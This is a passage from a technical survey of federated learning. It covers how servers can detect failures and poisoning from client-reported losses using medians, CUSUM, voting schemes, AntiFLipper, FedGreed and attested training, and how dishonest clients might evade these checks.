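| 10 rounds | 0.047 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 rounds | 0.034 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Long windows detect small changes that short ones miss, but they take longer to detect large ones. In this comparison, a five-round average detects a 50% rise as quickly as a single round does.

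False reports limit how far the server can lower its threshold. One dishonest client among the nine can shift each round's median by up to 0.04, and averaging doesn't reduce a shift that recurs every round. With a 20-round window and a threshold of 0.034, that client could cause a false alarm on its own. The threshold therefore has to stay above 0.04, however much averaging reduces the noise.

Some systems use reported losses to choose the window. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) studies how far back each client's training data should reach when clients' data change at different speeds. The server runs several candidate models side by side. Clients measure the candidates' losses on validation data and return a sum and a count, and the server gives more weight to the candidates that do well. A client that inflated its sum could steer the server towards a bad candidate, so this step would need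 a robust summary too.

### CUSUM: adding up the evidence

A server that doesn't know how large the next change will be can't know the best window. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids choosing one. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + ℓ_t), where ℓ_t = log(g(x_t)/f(x_t)).

Here x_t is the newest value, f is its probability density before the change and g its density afterwards. The alarm goes off when C_t reaches a threshold. For normally distributed values with mean μ, standard error s and a suspected rise of δ,

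ℓ_t = (δ/s²)(x_t − μ − δ/2),

so values above the halfway point between old and new count as evidence for a change, and values below it count against.

With μ = 1.00, s = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, each round adds 40(x_t − 1.05) to the CUSUM. If the medians are 1.01, 0.97, 1.12, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.13, with a real rise after the second, the CUSUM is 0, 0, 2.8, 4.0, 6.4 and 9.6. A threshold of log γ gives an average of at least γ rounds before a false alarm. For γ = 3,000 the threshold is 8.0, so the alarm goes off in the fourth round after the rise.

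The expected delay is roughly (log γ)/I, where I is the average evidence per round after the change. In this example I = δ²/(2s²) = 2, so the delay is about four rounds. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, being much more cautious adds only a few rounds. Raising γ from 3,000 to three million increases the delay to about seven and a half rounds.

The median is less efficient than the mean, so it takes longer to detect a real change. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that when some monitors in a group are compromised, combining their signals robustly multiplies the expected detection delay by π/2, an increase of 57%. With nine evaluators the factor is about 1.5. The extra delay matters for small changes that take many rounds to detect, but hardly for a collapse that shows at once.

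Dishonest clients set a stricter limit. If they can raise every round's median by b, and b exceeds δ/2, the CUSUM drifts upwards without any real change and eventually raises a false alarm. The server can therefore watch only for changes larger than twice the largest shift these clients can cause. No other method avoids this limit when reports are anonymous. As in the earlier comparison of two indistinguishable federations, the attacker can imitate the higher centre before a real rise and the lower one afterwards, so the server cannot detect the change, however long it watches.

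### Change detection with compromised sensors

If the server knows who sent each report, it can run a separate CUSUM for every client. Statisticians have studied this for sensor networks in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that the attacker may want to delay the alarm or cause false ones, and a good rule has to withstand both.

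Adding all the sensors' evidence into one CUSUM is the best rule when every sensor is honest. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, Bayraktar and Lai (2013) showed that it performs badly when a single compromised sensor sends a steadily rising signal whether or not anything has changed. The server has to raise its threshold to avoid false alarms, which also delays real ones. With N sensors, their bounds imply a delay of at least N/(3N − 2) times the average time to a false alarm. For nine sensors that is 36%, so a server set to average 3,000 rounds between false alarms would take over 1,000 rounds to detect a real change.

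The proposed remedy is to ignore the first sensor that raises an alarm and act when a second one does. If up to M sensors may be compromised, the server waits until M + 1 sensors have raised one.

#### How many sensors must agree

Suppose the server acts once d sensors have raised an alarm. By the same argument as for BaFFLe's voting threshold, d must be at least M + 1 and at most b, the number of honest sensors that the change affects. Since b can't exceed the total number of honest sensors, the honest sensors must outnumber the compromised ones.

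The condition also means that these rules don't guarantee an alarm when a change affects M or fewer honest sensors. Keeping a history for every client doesn't solve the problem of the ten clients.

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, compared three ways of using the individual CUSUMs:

- The d-th alarm counts every sensor whose CUSUM has ever crossed the threshold.
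- The voting rule requires d CUSUMs to be above the threshold at the same time.
- Low-Sum-CUSUM discards the M highest CUSUMs and adds up the rest, much like a trimmed mean with trimming only at the top.

Their worst case is severe. The attacker knows when the change will happen and sees all the honest data. For a long average time γ between false alarms, the worst-case delays are approximately

- log γ/I for the d-th alarm, whatever d is,
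- log γ/((d − M)I) for the voting rule,
- log γ/((b − M)I) for Low-Sum-CUSUM,

where I is now the evidence per round from one sensor. Voting is faster than counting alarms because chance rarely puts several CUSUMs above the line together, so the server can set the line lower.

Suppose two of nine clients are dishonest. Each honest client's loss fluctuates by 0.2 from round to round and rises by 0.2 at the change, so I = 0.5. With γ = 3,000, the formulas give these delays in rounds.

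| Honest clients affected | Third alarm | Vote of seven | Low-Sum-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 16 | no guarantee | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | no guarantee | 16 |
| 2 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A server that knew which two clients were lying would need only 2.3 rounds when all seven honest clients are affected. By these formulas, Low-Sum-CUSUM is as fast as the best vote, and it doesn't need to know how many clients the change will affect. But the formulas give only the leading term for very large γ, and the ranking can differ in small groups. In simulations with one compromised and five honest sensors, Low-Sum-CUSUM was the fastest. With two compromised and three honest sensors, it was the slowest, and waiting for the third alarm was best. Fellouris and colleagues proved that the ranking in the second case always holds when honest sensors outnumber compromised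 ones by exactly one.

Pooling sensors in groups before counting alarms, which resembles the median of means, gives an intermediate detection delay. With nine sensors in three groups and one sensor compromised, the server waits for two groups to raise an alarm. When all honest sensors are affected, the formula gives a delay of 5.3 rounds, compared with 16 for the second individual alarm and 2.3 for Low-Sum-CUSUM.

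#### Why no rule is faster

Fellouris and colleagues conjectured that log γ/((b − M)I) was the best possible delay. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, proved it using what they call the reverse attack, in which compromised sensors send data that look changed before the change and normal after it.

Each compromised sensor cancels one honest sensor by reporting the opposite. It looks normal if the change has happened and changed if it hasn't. Either way, the server sees one changed and one normal sensor, and because it doesn't know which is honest, it learns nothing from the pair. This leaves b − M honest sensors.

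Huang and colleagues also note that the voting rule reaches this limit even though each sensor sends only one bit, provided that d equals the number of honest sensors affected. A yes or no from each client is therefore as good as the full number for detecting a change in the long run.

#### How far this applies to federated learning

The proofs assume that the server knows the distribution of honest values before and after the change, that these distributions are the same for all honest sensors, and that values are independent. They also assume that every sensor reports in every round, that the compromised sensors stay the same, and that all affected sensors change at the same moment. Few federations meet all these assumptions. Honest losses fall during training, so the distribution before the change isn't fixed, and some clients always have harder data than others. However, Bayraktar and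 Lai say that their second-alarm rule still works if sensors have different signal strengths and noise levels.

A dozen hospitals that report every round come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions if the server compares each one with its own recent trend. With millions of phones, the server can't build a history for each one, so it can only run a CUSUM on the round's median. But the rule for d doesn't depend on any of the distributional assumptions, and it applies to any vote.

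### Letting clients vote on a model

Comparing the median report with a threshold amounts to taking a majority vote. With nine clients, for example, the median loss exceeds 1.25 exactly when at least five clients report a loss above 1.25. In systems where clients vote explicitly, each client makes its own judgement and can use details that a single loss value doesn't contain.

#### BaFFLe

In BaFFLe, the server discards a new model if at least q of n voters object. Each voter receives the new model and a series of earlier approved ones, measures how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next, and objects if the latest change is an outlier compared with the previous ones. A backdoor often affects one or two classes while overall accuracy barely changes, so average loss might not reveal it.

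Andreina and colleagues tested this with ten voters per round on small photographs and on handwriting. They started from a well-trained model and injected three poisoned updates in each of five runs. These results are for a quorum of five with only clients voting, and for one division of the data between clients and server.

| Earlier models compared | Photographs: good models rejected | Photographs: poisoned models accepted | Handwriting: good models rejected | Handwriting: poisoned models accepted |
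|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The number of past models in the history matters a great deal, but a longer history isn't consistently better or worse. Ten models were too few for handwriting, and thirty were too many for photographs. Andreina and colleagues chose twenty, which did well on both. But each setting had at most 15 attacks, so even where none were missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

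The server rejected 11% to 19% of good models when it judged alone on its own small dataset in the photograph tests with twenty earlier models, so the vote clearly helped. Quorums of five to seven worked best for photographs, because lower ones rejected more good models and higher ones let more poisoned models through.

Honest voters can also mistake progress for an attack. Early in training, error rates swing widely from round to round, so a voter would object to many legitimate updates. For this reason, Andreina and colleagues started the voting only after about 500 rounds in the test that began with an untrained model. They argue that backdoors planted before then fade on their own, and in their photograph tests such backdoors faded within about a round.

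The number of lying voters that BaFFLe can withstand was calculated rather than measured. When the attacker tuned the poisoned update to escape notice, up to five of the ten voters missed it. Andreina and colleagues conclude that three liars would be tolerable, because half of the seven honest voters, 3.5, still outnumber three. But the quorum must be a whole number, so it would have to be at least four to stop three liars from rejecting a good model, and four of the seven honest voters would then have to notice the poisoning. Two liars is a safer figure, because four of the eight honest voters would then object and a quorum of three or four would work. The quorum of five used in most of the experiments would still let the poisoned model through.

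#### Client-side detection

In *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) have clients vote on parts of each round's work. The server averages the updates in small batches and sends each resulting trial model to a few clients that didn't contribute to it. These clients answer only yes or no for each class. The researchers considered asking how many examples the model classified correctly, but a dishonest client could report an arbitrarily large number.

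If r of e evaluators object to a trial model, the server multiplies its weight by

c = max(0, v(1 − 4(r − 1)²/(e − 2)²)), with v = 0.5.

One objection halves a model's weight, and objections from at least half the evaluators reduce it to zero. A model without objections should keep its full weight, so the formula makes sense only for r ≥ 1. In a test with ten trial models, one of them poisoned, a factor of 0.75 didn't stop the backdoor, but a factor of 0.5 cut its success rate to about 15%.

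This makes the system act quickly on a single warning, whether the warning is honest or false. Suppose that three evaluators judge each trial model and 10% of evaluators are dishonest. If the dishonest evaluators object to every model, 27% of sound models lose at least half their weight, and 2.8% lose all of it. Zhao and colleagues calculate the opposite risk, that a poisoned model goes to three malicious evaluators who all approve it. They put this probability at 0.0003 when ten of 100 clients are malicious. Their choice of v therefore protects well against evaluators who hide damage, but poorly against those who report damage that doesn't exist.

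### Looking above the median

The rule for d suggests a better way to detect failures that affect a minority of clients. If at most m reports can be false, the server can check the (m + 1)th-highest report. When that report is above the threshold, at least one honest report is too, so false reports alone can't have caused the alarm. The alarm also goes off whenever a failure pushes the reports of m + 1 honest clients above the threshold. In the example of ten clients, a server designed to handle at most two false reports checks the third-highest, which is 3.0, and reacts. The median is the right choice only when nearly half the reports could be false.

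In a large federation with 300 evaluators and 10% dishonest clients, a round contains about 30 false reports, and more than 46 occur in only about one round in 1,000. The server can therefore watch the 47th-highest report, roughly the 84th percentile, instead of the median, and notice a failure that affects 16% of clients rather than 50%.

False reports can shift higher percentiles more easily, though. If 10% of reports are false and all of those are high, they raise the 84th percentile by about 0.52σ, compared with 0.14σ for the median. Some honest clients always have high losses, so the server should compare each percentile with its own past values rather than a fixed limit. Tracking several percentiles also lets the server respond in proportion, since a rise in the median can justify a rollback, while a rise in only the 84th percentile is a reason to investigate further.

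#### Known subgroups

Failures often affect a group of clients that the organisers know about, such as those in one region or those with the same phone model or type of scanner. A separate median for each group will show a failure that the overall median hides. If the three clients that reported 3.0 are the only ones with a new camera, the median for that camera is 3.0.

However, an attacker needs fewer dishonest clients to control a small group. In the table, 20% of clients are assumed to be dishonest and spread at random over ten groups.

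| Evaluators per group | False majority in a given group | False majority in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 67% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Under these assumptions, groups of three are useless and groups of 25 are safe, provided that attackers also can't choose which group they join. In the version of Zhao and colleagues' system for skewed data, clients declare which classes they have enough examples of, and the server assigns evaluations accordingly. Dishonest clients could all claim the same rare class and dominate the vote on it. DriftGuard groups devices by which parts of the on-device model their data activate. The devices report this information themselves, so they could also falsify it.

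DriftGuard limits the damage from a false alarm. When one group's accuracy falls, the server retrains only that group's parameters, and it retrains the shared ones only when the whole system has drifted. Han and colleagues introduced this to reduce the computation needed for retraining, and it did so by up to 83% with equal or better accuracy. If some devices were dishonest, it would also keep an attacker who captured one small group from rolling back everybody's model.

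#### Finding the cause

More information about the clients' data can help to explain a rise in loss. *FedDAA* (2025) describes a system that ignores losses and summarises each client's data in a few typical points, called prototypes. If a client's prototypes move from one known cluster to another between two periods, the system treats this as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and the client trains on new data only. Otherwise, the client trains on old and new data together. The method separates kinds of honest change well enough to act on them, but a dishonest client can falsify its prototypes as easily as its loss.

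A second sample is harder to fake. When three clients with the new camera report 3.0, the server can draw 25 other clients with that camera and take their median. If the failure is real, they will confirm it. If the three were lying and 20% of clients are dishonest, the probability of a false confirmation is 0.04%. The check takes one extra round, during which the server can keep the last approved model in use. It works only where enough similar clients exist. If one hospital has the only scanner of its kind, someone has to test the model on site.

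## Honest clients with unusual data, and lies that look honest

A hospital with the only scanner of its kind is an extreme case of skewed data. Almost every federation has some skew, and it can make honest reports differ so much that a server mistakes an honest client for a dishonest one.

### How skew spreads honest reports

Researchers usually study skew by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. At α = 0.1, most clients hold more than a handful of examples from only a few classes, while at α = 5 they all hold a similar mix.

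Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, trained classifiers of news articles with ten honest clients. At α = 0.1, a small network averaged 86.6% accuracy across clients but only 54.5% for the worst one. With a larger, pretrained language model, the figures were 80.8% and 30.7%. At α = 0.5 and above, the worst client was always within 6 points of the average. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern is easy to explain, because they scored each client on test examples of the classes it held. A model that has learned some classes badly does badly for clients that hold little else.

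Reports also vary widely when the data come from real users or devices. The table shows accuracies after ordinary training on four datasets in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019). The standard deviations are the square roots of the paper's variances. The last column uses the earlier formula for the median's worst shift, so it is only a rough guide where accuracies are far from normally distributed.

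| Dataset | Average | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth | Standard deviation | Median's worst shift, 20% false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 27 points | 8.6 points |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 17 points | 5.4 points |
| Tweets | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100% | 26 points | 8.4 points |
| Shakespeare | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 9 points | 2.9 points |

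Training can narrow the spread in accuracy between clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* introduces q-FedAvg, a compromise between FedAvg and training for the worst client. On the vehicle data, it raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9% without lowering the average, and the standard deviation fell to 7 points. That would reduce the median's worst shift from 5.4 points to 2.2. But q-FedAvg is somewhat vulnerable to clients that report inflated losses.

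### The median and the population average

The mean of the clients' accuracies, weighted by their numbers of examples, equals the accuracy on the pooled data, so it stays the same however the examples are divided among the clients. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) redistributed evaluation data to make clients more alike. This made no difference to the quality of the training settings they chose when every client reported, but skewed data led to worse choices when only a sample did.

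The median depends on which clients hold which examples. Suppose a model gets 90% of an easy class right and 50% of a hard one. Five clients have nine easy examples for every hard one, and four clients have the reverse. The first group measures an accuracy of 0.86 and the second 0.54, so the mean is 0.72 but the median is 0.86. If the same examples were spread evenly, every client would measure 0.72, and the median would equal the mean. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, but on the tweets that limit is 26 points.

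### Why distance from the median is a poor sign of dishonesty

In Naseer and Shoaib's test, a server that flagged every client more than 30 points below the average would have flagged the pretrained model's lowest-scoring client, although it was honest. A looser limit may flag no clients at all. On the tweets, a limit of three standard deviations below the average would be negative, so even a client reporting an accuracy of 0 would pass.

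Unusually good reports are no more suspicious than unusually bad ones. On two of their four datasets, Kuo and colleagues found models that made no errors for a few clients but did badly overall. They then simulated a server that received reports mostly from clients for which the model worked well. Every report was honest, but when the server sampled few clients, it chose settings that led to an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing because the dataset's small photographs fall into ten classes.

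A lying client can choose how far its report is from the median. If it repeats the previous round's median, its report will usually be closer to the new median than most honest reports are.

### AntiFLipper: allowing for each client's classes

AntiFLipper, a defence by Rahman and colleagues, is meant to catch clients that train on flipped labels. Its first version, from 2025, compared each client's reported accuracy with the average across clients. All clients started with equal trust. In every round, the server raised or lowered each client's trust in proportion to the square of the gap between its reported accuracy and the average, then rescaled all the trust values to add up to 1. It expelled clients whose trust stayed too low for several rounds.

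An honest client with mostly hard examples performs below the average every time, so this rule eventually expels it. The December 2026 version therefore compares each client's performance with what the server would expect from that client's mix of classes.

1. Each client measures the shared model on its own data. For every class, it reports how many examples it has and how many the model got right. With ten classes this takes 84 bytes.
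2. The server pools the counts, giving more weight to trusted clients, and estimates the model's accuracy Â_k on each class k.
3. For client j, with a share π_jk of its examples in class k, the server calculates an expected accuracy of Σ_k π_jk Â_k.
4. It subtracts this from the accuracy a_j that the client measured. The difference is the residual, r_j = a_j − Σ_k π_jk Â_k.
5. It uses the residuals to adjust trust and expel clients, but always keeps at least 60% of them.
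6. As a second test, it checks the direction in which each client's update moves the last layer of the model.

In the example with easy and hard classes, a client with 90% hard examples has an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.54. The client measures 0.54, so its residual is zero, although its accuracy is 0.18 below the average.

Suppose a client with equal numbers of both classes swaps the two labels and honestly reports the accuracy it measures. The model agrees with the wrong label on 10% of the client's easy examples and 50% of its hard ones, so the client measures 0.30. The server expects 0.70, so the residual is −0.40. If the client swaps only a quarter of its labels, chosen at random, the residual is −0.10 and detection takes longer.

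Rahman and colleagues prove both results in general. If the server knows the true class accuracies, an honest client's expected residual is zero for every mix of classes. The proof assumes the model is equally accurate on a given class at every client. A hospital whose scans of a common disease are unusually blurred would still have a negative residual.

#### The check on the last layer

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. Training on a picture of a cat labelled "dog" pushes the dog row towards the features of cats and the cat row away from them, the opposite of what honest training does. The server takes the median of all clients' changes to this layer, one parameter at a time, and compares the direction of each client's change with the direction of the median. In the network used for the CIFAR-10 tests, this layer has only 5,130 parameters, so these steps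 take little compute.

Honest clients' updates also point in different directions when their data are skewed. To avoid false alarms, the server flags a client only if its direction differs from the others by more than three times the usual spread.

#### The CIFAR-10 tests

These tests used 20 clients. When there were attackers, there were eight of them (40% of the federation), and the figures out of 24 combine three such runs.

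| Skew | Attackers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | none | Raw accuracy reports | 18.3 of 20 honest clients expelled on average |
| Severe | none | AntiFLipper | no honest clients expelled |
| Moderate | honest reports | AntiFLipper | all attackers caught, no honest clients expelled |
| Moderate | faked reports | AntiFLipper | all attackers caught |
| Severe | honest reports | AntiFLipper | 23 of 24 attackers caught |
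| Severe | faked reports | AntiFLipper | 1 of 24 attackers caught |

The first two rows strongly support adjusting reports for class mix. The rule that keeps at least 60% of clients cannot explain the improvement, because it would still have allowed eight expulsions.

The last two rows show how much the defence depends on clients' reports. The attackers trained on flipped labels in both tests, and only their reports differed. Faking the reports cut the number of attackers caught from 23 to 1, so the check on the last layer was evidently almost useless under severe skew. Under moderate skew, that check probably caught most of the attackers who faked their reports, since the reports themselves showed little sign of the attack. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also evade the check under moderate skew by aligning their last-layer changes with the median. They did not test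 this, or attackers who collude.

With moderate skew and attackers that flipped all their labels, AntiFLipper reached 72.0% accuracy, against 69.2% for the best of six other defences. With severe skew and no attackers, it reached 54.3%, against 57.6% for FedAvg. Weighting clients by trust instead of dataset size may explain some of that gap, but nobody has tested weighting by both.

### Why reports alone cannot expose a good fake

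The fakers in these tests sent correct measurements of the shared model, taken with their original labels.

Rahman and colleagues prove that a detector that reads only reports can do no better than chance at telling the attacker's report from an honest client's, provided that the shared model does not depend on the labels the attacker trains with. Under that assumption, both reports come from the same calculation on the same kind of data, so they have the same distribution.

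If the assumption holds in every round, the argument also applies to whole series of reports. Averaging each client's reports over time would not help. Neither would the loss-trend test by Bhaskar and colleagues, which looks for reported losses that jump or stall, because a faker's reported losses would fall as steadily as anyone else's.

#### Does the assumption hold?

It holds in the first round, before the attacker has contributed anything. After that, the model has learned from the flipped labels. If this damages a whole class, accuracy falls for every client with that class, so the damage does not identify the attacker. But the model may also have partly memorised the attacker's own images with their wrong labels. In that case it does slightly worse on those images than on an honest client's, and a faked report can come out slightly too low.

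This gives the server a clue only if the attacker sends exactly what it measured. An attacker could keep some images out of training and measure the model on those, or add a few correct predictions to its counts. To get the amount right, it needs to know how much better the model does on images that an honest client has trained on, which it can learn by training honestly for a few rounds. The assumption is therefore not strictly true after the first round, but an attacker who adjusts its report can hide most of the difference. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that a defence cannot rely on this clue.

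#### What this means for medians

A faked report of this kind does not distort a median, because the performance figure it gives is correct. A report with a false figure can distort the median and may still look ordinary.

In the example of nine evaluators, suppose that the client with a loss of 0.80 reports 1.10. The median rises from 1.00 to 1.04. The false report looks plausible because two honest clients have losses of 1.08 and 1.12. The median limits the effect of the lie without identifying the liar.

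### The class averages can be falsified too

In AntiFLipper, the server pools the clients' own counts into a weighted average to get the expected accuracy for each class. A flipper that holds a large share of the examples labelled as one class can distort this average even if it reports honestly. Suppose the model's true accuracy on a class is 0.70, and a flipper with 80% of the examples labelled as that class measures 0.05. The pooled accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. The flipper's accuracy is only 0.13 below this expected value, although it is 0.65 below the true accuracy.

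A client that invents its counts can do more damage. Suppose eleven equally trusted clients each hold 100 examples of a class, and the model gets half of them right. If one client instead claims 2,000 examples, all correct, the pooled accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.83. An honest client with data only from that class then has a residual of −0.33, almost as bad as the label-swapping client's in the earlier example. Trust weighting reduces the effect once the liar has lost trust, but a claim of perfect accuracy gives the server little reason to lower that trust. Capping each client's counts would help.

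#### A median for each class

A more robust server could calculate each client's accuracy on a class and take the median across the clients that have data for that class. In the first example, if most of those clients were honest, the median would be 0.70 and the flipper's full gap would be visible.

This requires enough clients per class. In *Hidden in Rounds* (2026), a simulation with ten classes and α = 0.1, each class still appeared at 11 of 20 clients, 30 of 50, or 55 of 100. When 11 clients hold a class, at least six of them must be dishonest to control its median, so four dishonest clients in the whole federation are too few. If there were eight among the 20, as in the AntiFLipper tests, and they were spread at random, they would form a majority of the 11 in about 16% of classes.

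Dishonest clients can also claim classes they do not have. If all eight claimed every class, each class would have fewer than seven honest clients on average, and the dishonest clients would control most of the medians. With four dishonest clients, each class would have about nine honest ones on average.

Small counts also make reports unreliable. One client in *Hidden in Rounds* had only nine examples of its most common class. If the true accuracy is 50%, a measurement on nine examples is typically off by 17 percentage points. The server could require a minimum number of examples or use a weighted median with capped weights.

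Taking the median for each class would also bring the summary closer to the population average. In the example with an easy and a hard class, the class medians are 0.90 and 0.50. Weighting them by each class's share of all examples gives 0.72, the same as the mean, while the median across clients is 0.86. Clients report these shares too, so the shares also need protection.

None of this would catch more of the fakers, because their figures for each class are correct and so agree with a robust estimate at least as well as with a pooled one.

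### Testing clients on the server's own data

To catch fakers, the server needs evidence outside their control. Other clients can provide it by testing an update on their own data, even in encrypted form, but the simplest source is a dataset that the server itself holds.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which clients send their newly trained models without reporting losses, and the server measures each model's loss on trusted data. The server then sorts the losses into a low and a high group, using a standard clustering method that starts from the lowest and highest values, and averages only the models in the low group.

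The theory behind this requires at least one honest client, but not an honest majority. Suppose the loss on the server's data is always within δ of the true loss, and the server keeps only the best-scoring model. That model's loss on the server's data is no higher than the honest models' average, so its true loss is at most 2δ above their average true loss, however many attackers there are.

In the experiments, five of ten clients attacked from round 15 on. When they flipped labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.9%, compared with 67.0% without an attack and 33.2% for a median of the updates. Both the clients and the server had evenly mixed data, which is the easiest case. The clustering produces two groups even when nobody is attacking. This did no visible harm with evenly mixed data, but with skewed data the high group could consist of honest clients with rare classes.

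#### FedGreed

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) also tests every client's model on trusted data, but sets the number of models to use by trial.

1. The server ranks the models by loss and starts with the best.
2. It averages in the next-best model and measures the loss of the result.
3. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the new average and tries the next model. Otherwise it stops and uses the average it had before.

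This was tested with skewed data, again with ten clients. The table compares FedGreed with a median of the updates. It gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies with five attackers, averaged over the rounds after the attack began.

| Attack | FedGreed, α = 1 | Median, α = 1 | FedGreed, α = 0.1 | Median, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.2% | 49.9% | 48.5% |
| Flipped labels | 61.6% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 24.2% |
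| Random noise | 61.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

At α = 1, with eight attackers out of ten clients flipping labels, FedGreed kept an accuracy of 96.8% on handwritten digits, while the median of the updates fell below 1%. At α = 0.1, it couldn't withstand noise. On pictures of clothing, three noisy clients reduced its accuracy to 19%, while the median reached 65%.

Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest client whose data covers very few classes may produce a model that scores almost as badly on the server's balanced data as a noisy one. The 2δ bound has the same weakness, because it compares the chosen model only with individual honest models, which may all be poor under severe skew. The researchers call this vulnerability rare, but in their tests, noise under severe skew left FedGreed below 20% accuracy in seven of nine settings.

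The server also needs suitable data. In both sets of CIFAR-10 experiments, it scored the models on 5,000 images from the standard test set, as many as an average client had for training. A real server may only have data from another source. When Kuo and colleagues used substitute data to choose training settings, the results were competitive if the data resembled the clients' data, but sometimes worse than choosing at random if it didn't. But when client reports were very noisy, even a poor substitute could work better than relying on them.

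The server can also test the shared model on its own data, and no client can falsify that result. But this test would miss failures on data that only the clients have, and detecting those failures is often the reason for asking clients to report.

### Checking the client's software

The server can check how a client's device produced its results, rather than checking the results themselves. Google's attestation, mentioned earlier, shows only that a phone and its app are genuine. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that also records what the training program does while it runs.

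A recorder in a protected part of the processor logs the order of the program's steps and any changes to important values, including the training data, model weights and loss. It signs the log with a key that the rest of the device can't reach. The signature also covers a new random number from the server, so a client can't reuse an old log. The server compares the log with what the program should have done and rejects the update if they differ.

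Skewed data doesn't weaken Sentinel's check, because the server never compares clients with each other. In tests with 100 clients, attackers tried to plant a backdoor by redirecting the program to malicious code or replacing its results. The tests used two image datasets, each with evenly mixed and skewed data. The backdoor never worked with Sentinel, but with FedAvg it worked on 8% to 71% of the attackers' inputs. On small Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 9% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory.

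The perfect score is less surprising given that every attack tampered with the running program, which is what Sentinel monitors. Sentinel also assumes that the protected hardware and the recording code are sound. Zhang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as manipulating a sensor's input. Sentinel locks the dataset only once the program has loaded it, so a client that flips its labels beforehand would still produce a valid log.

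Such a log could prove that a reported loss came from running the real model on the data the client loaded, so a client could no longer invent a number. It could also prevent the attack that defeated AntiFLipper, in which a client uses one set of labels for training and another for its report. If the attested program loads a single dataset and uses it for both, a label flipper has to report its low accuracy on the flipped labels. AntiFLipper caught 23 of 24 attackers under severe skew when they reported this way. Neither team has tested AntiFLipper with such a log, and the combination would work only where every client has the necessary hardware.

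## When a report decides how its sender is treated

If the server combines all clients' reports into one shared figure, such as the loss it compares with the rollback threshold, the outcome is the same for every client. But if it uses a client's own report to decide whether that client trains, how much its update counts or how much to pay it, the client can benefit from a false report that leaves the shared figure unchanged.

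### Why exaggerating to a median does not pay

Suppose three hospitals measure losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 for a shared model. The server publishes one figure for the group, and each hospital wants it as close as possible to its own loss, perhaps because doctors everywhere will use the figure to decide how cautiously to use the model.

If the server publishes the mean, honest reports give 1.1. The third hospital can raise this to 1.5 by reporting 2.7. The first can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 1.23, and the third can restore 1.5 by reporting 3.5. If the second hospital also reports 0, the third reports 4.5. The contest ends with a published mean of 1.5 and three false reports, because nobody can report a loss below 0.

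If the server publishes the median, honest reports give 1.0. The third hospital wants a higher figure, but its report is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing, and reporting less than 1.0 would lower the median. Similarly, the first hospital wants a lower figure but could only raise the median by changing its report. The second already has its preferred figure. Each hospital does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

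The same argument works for any odd number of participants, as long as each has a single preferred outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and the median is the central example in the theory of voting. Suppose a rule asks participants only for their preferred values, treats them all alike, and never picks an outcome when another would suit some of them better and none worse. If the rule is strategy-proof, it must choose the median of the reported values, possibly with some fixed values added to the list, but fewer than the number of participants.

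The third-highest of ten reports belongs to this family because it equals the median of a list containing the ten reports, seven fixed values above them all and two fixed values below. A server can therefore use a high percentile to detect failures affecting a minority and keep the median's resistance to exaggeration. A trimmed mean lacks this resistance, because any client whose report is among those averaged can move the result a little.

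#### Saboteurs and colluders

The result assumes that a client's honest report is also its preferred outcome. But a saboteur who wants to force a rollback prefers the highest possible figure, whatever loss it measured. In the earlier example, the client with a loss of 0.80 moved the median to 1.04 by reporting 1.10, which a saboteur would count as a gain. Only the range of the honest reports limits how much a saboteur can gain this way.

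Clients that each want the median to match their own loss cannot all gain by colluding. To raise the median, at least one client whose loss is at or below it has to report a higher value, which moves the median further from what that client wanted. But the others could pay that client to do so. The argument also fails if one attacker owns all the colluding accounts, because the accounts then have no separate preferences.

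### Gaining from a lie that moves no summary

FPP, a system by Assumpcao and Villas, averages reported losses to decide on rollbacks. It also picks the six evaluators with the highest losses to train the model. In the example, the client with a loss of 0.80 ranks last, so it would not train. If it reports 0.97 instead, it takes the place of the client with a loss of 0.96. The mean rises from 1.00 to 1.02, and the median stays at 1.00.

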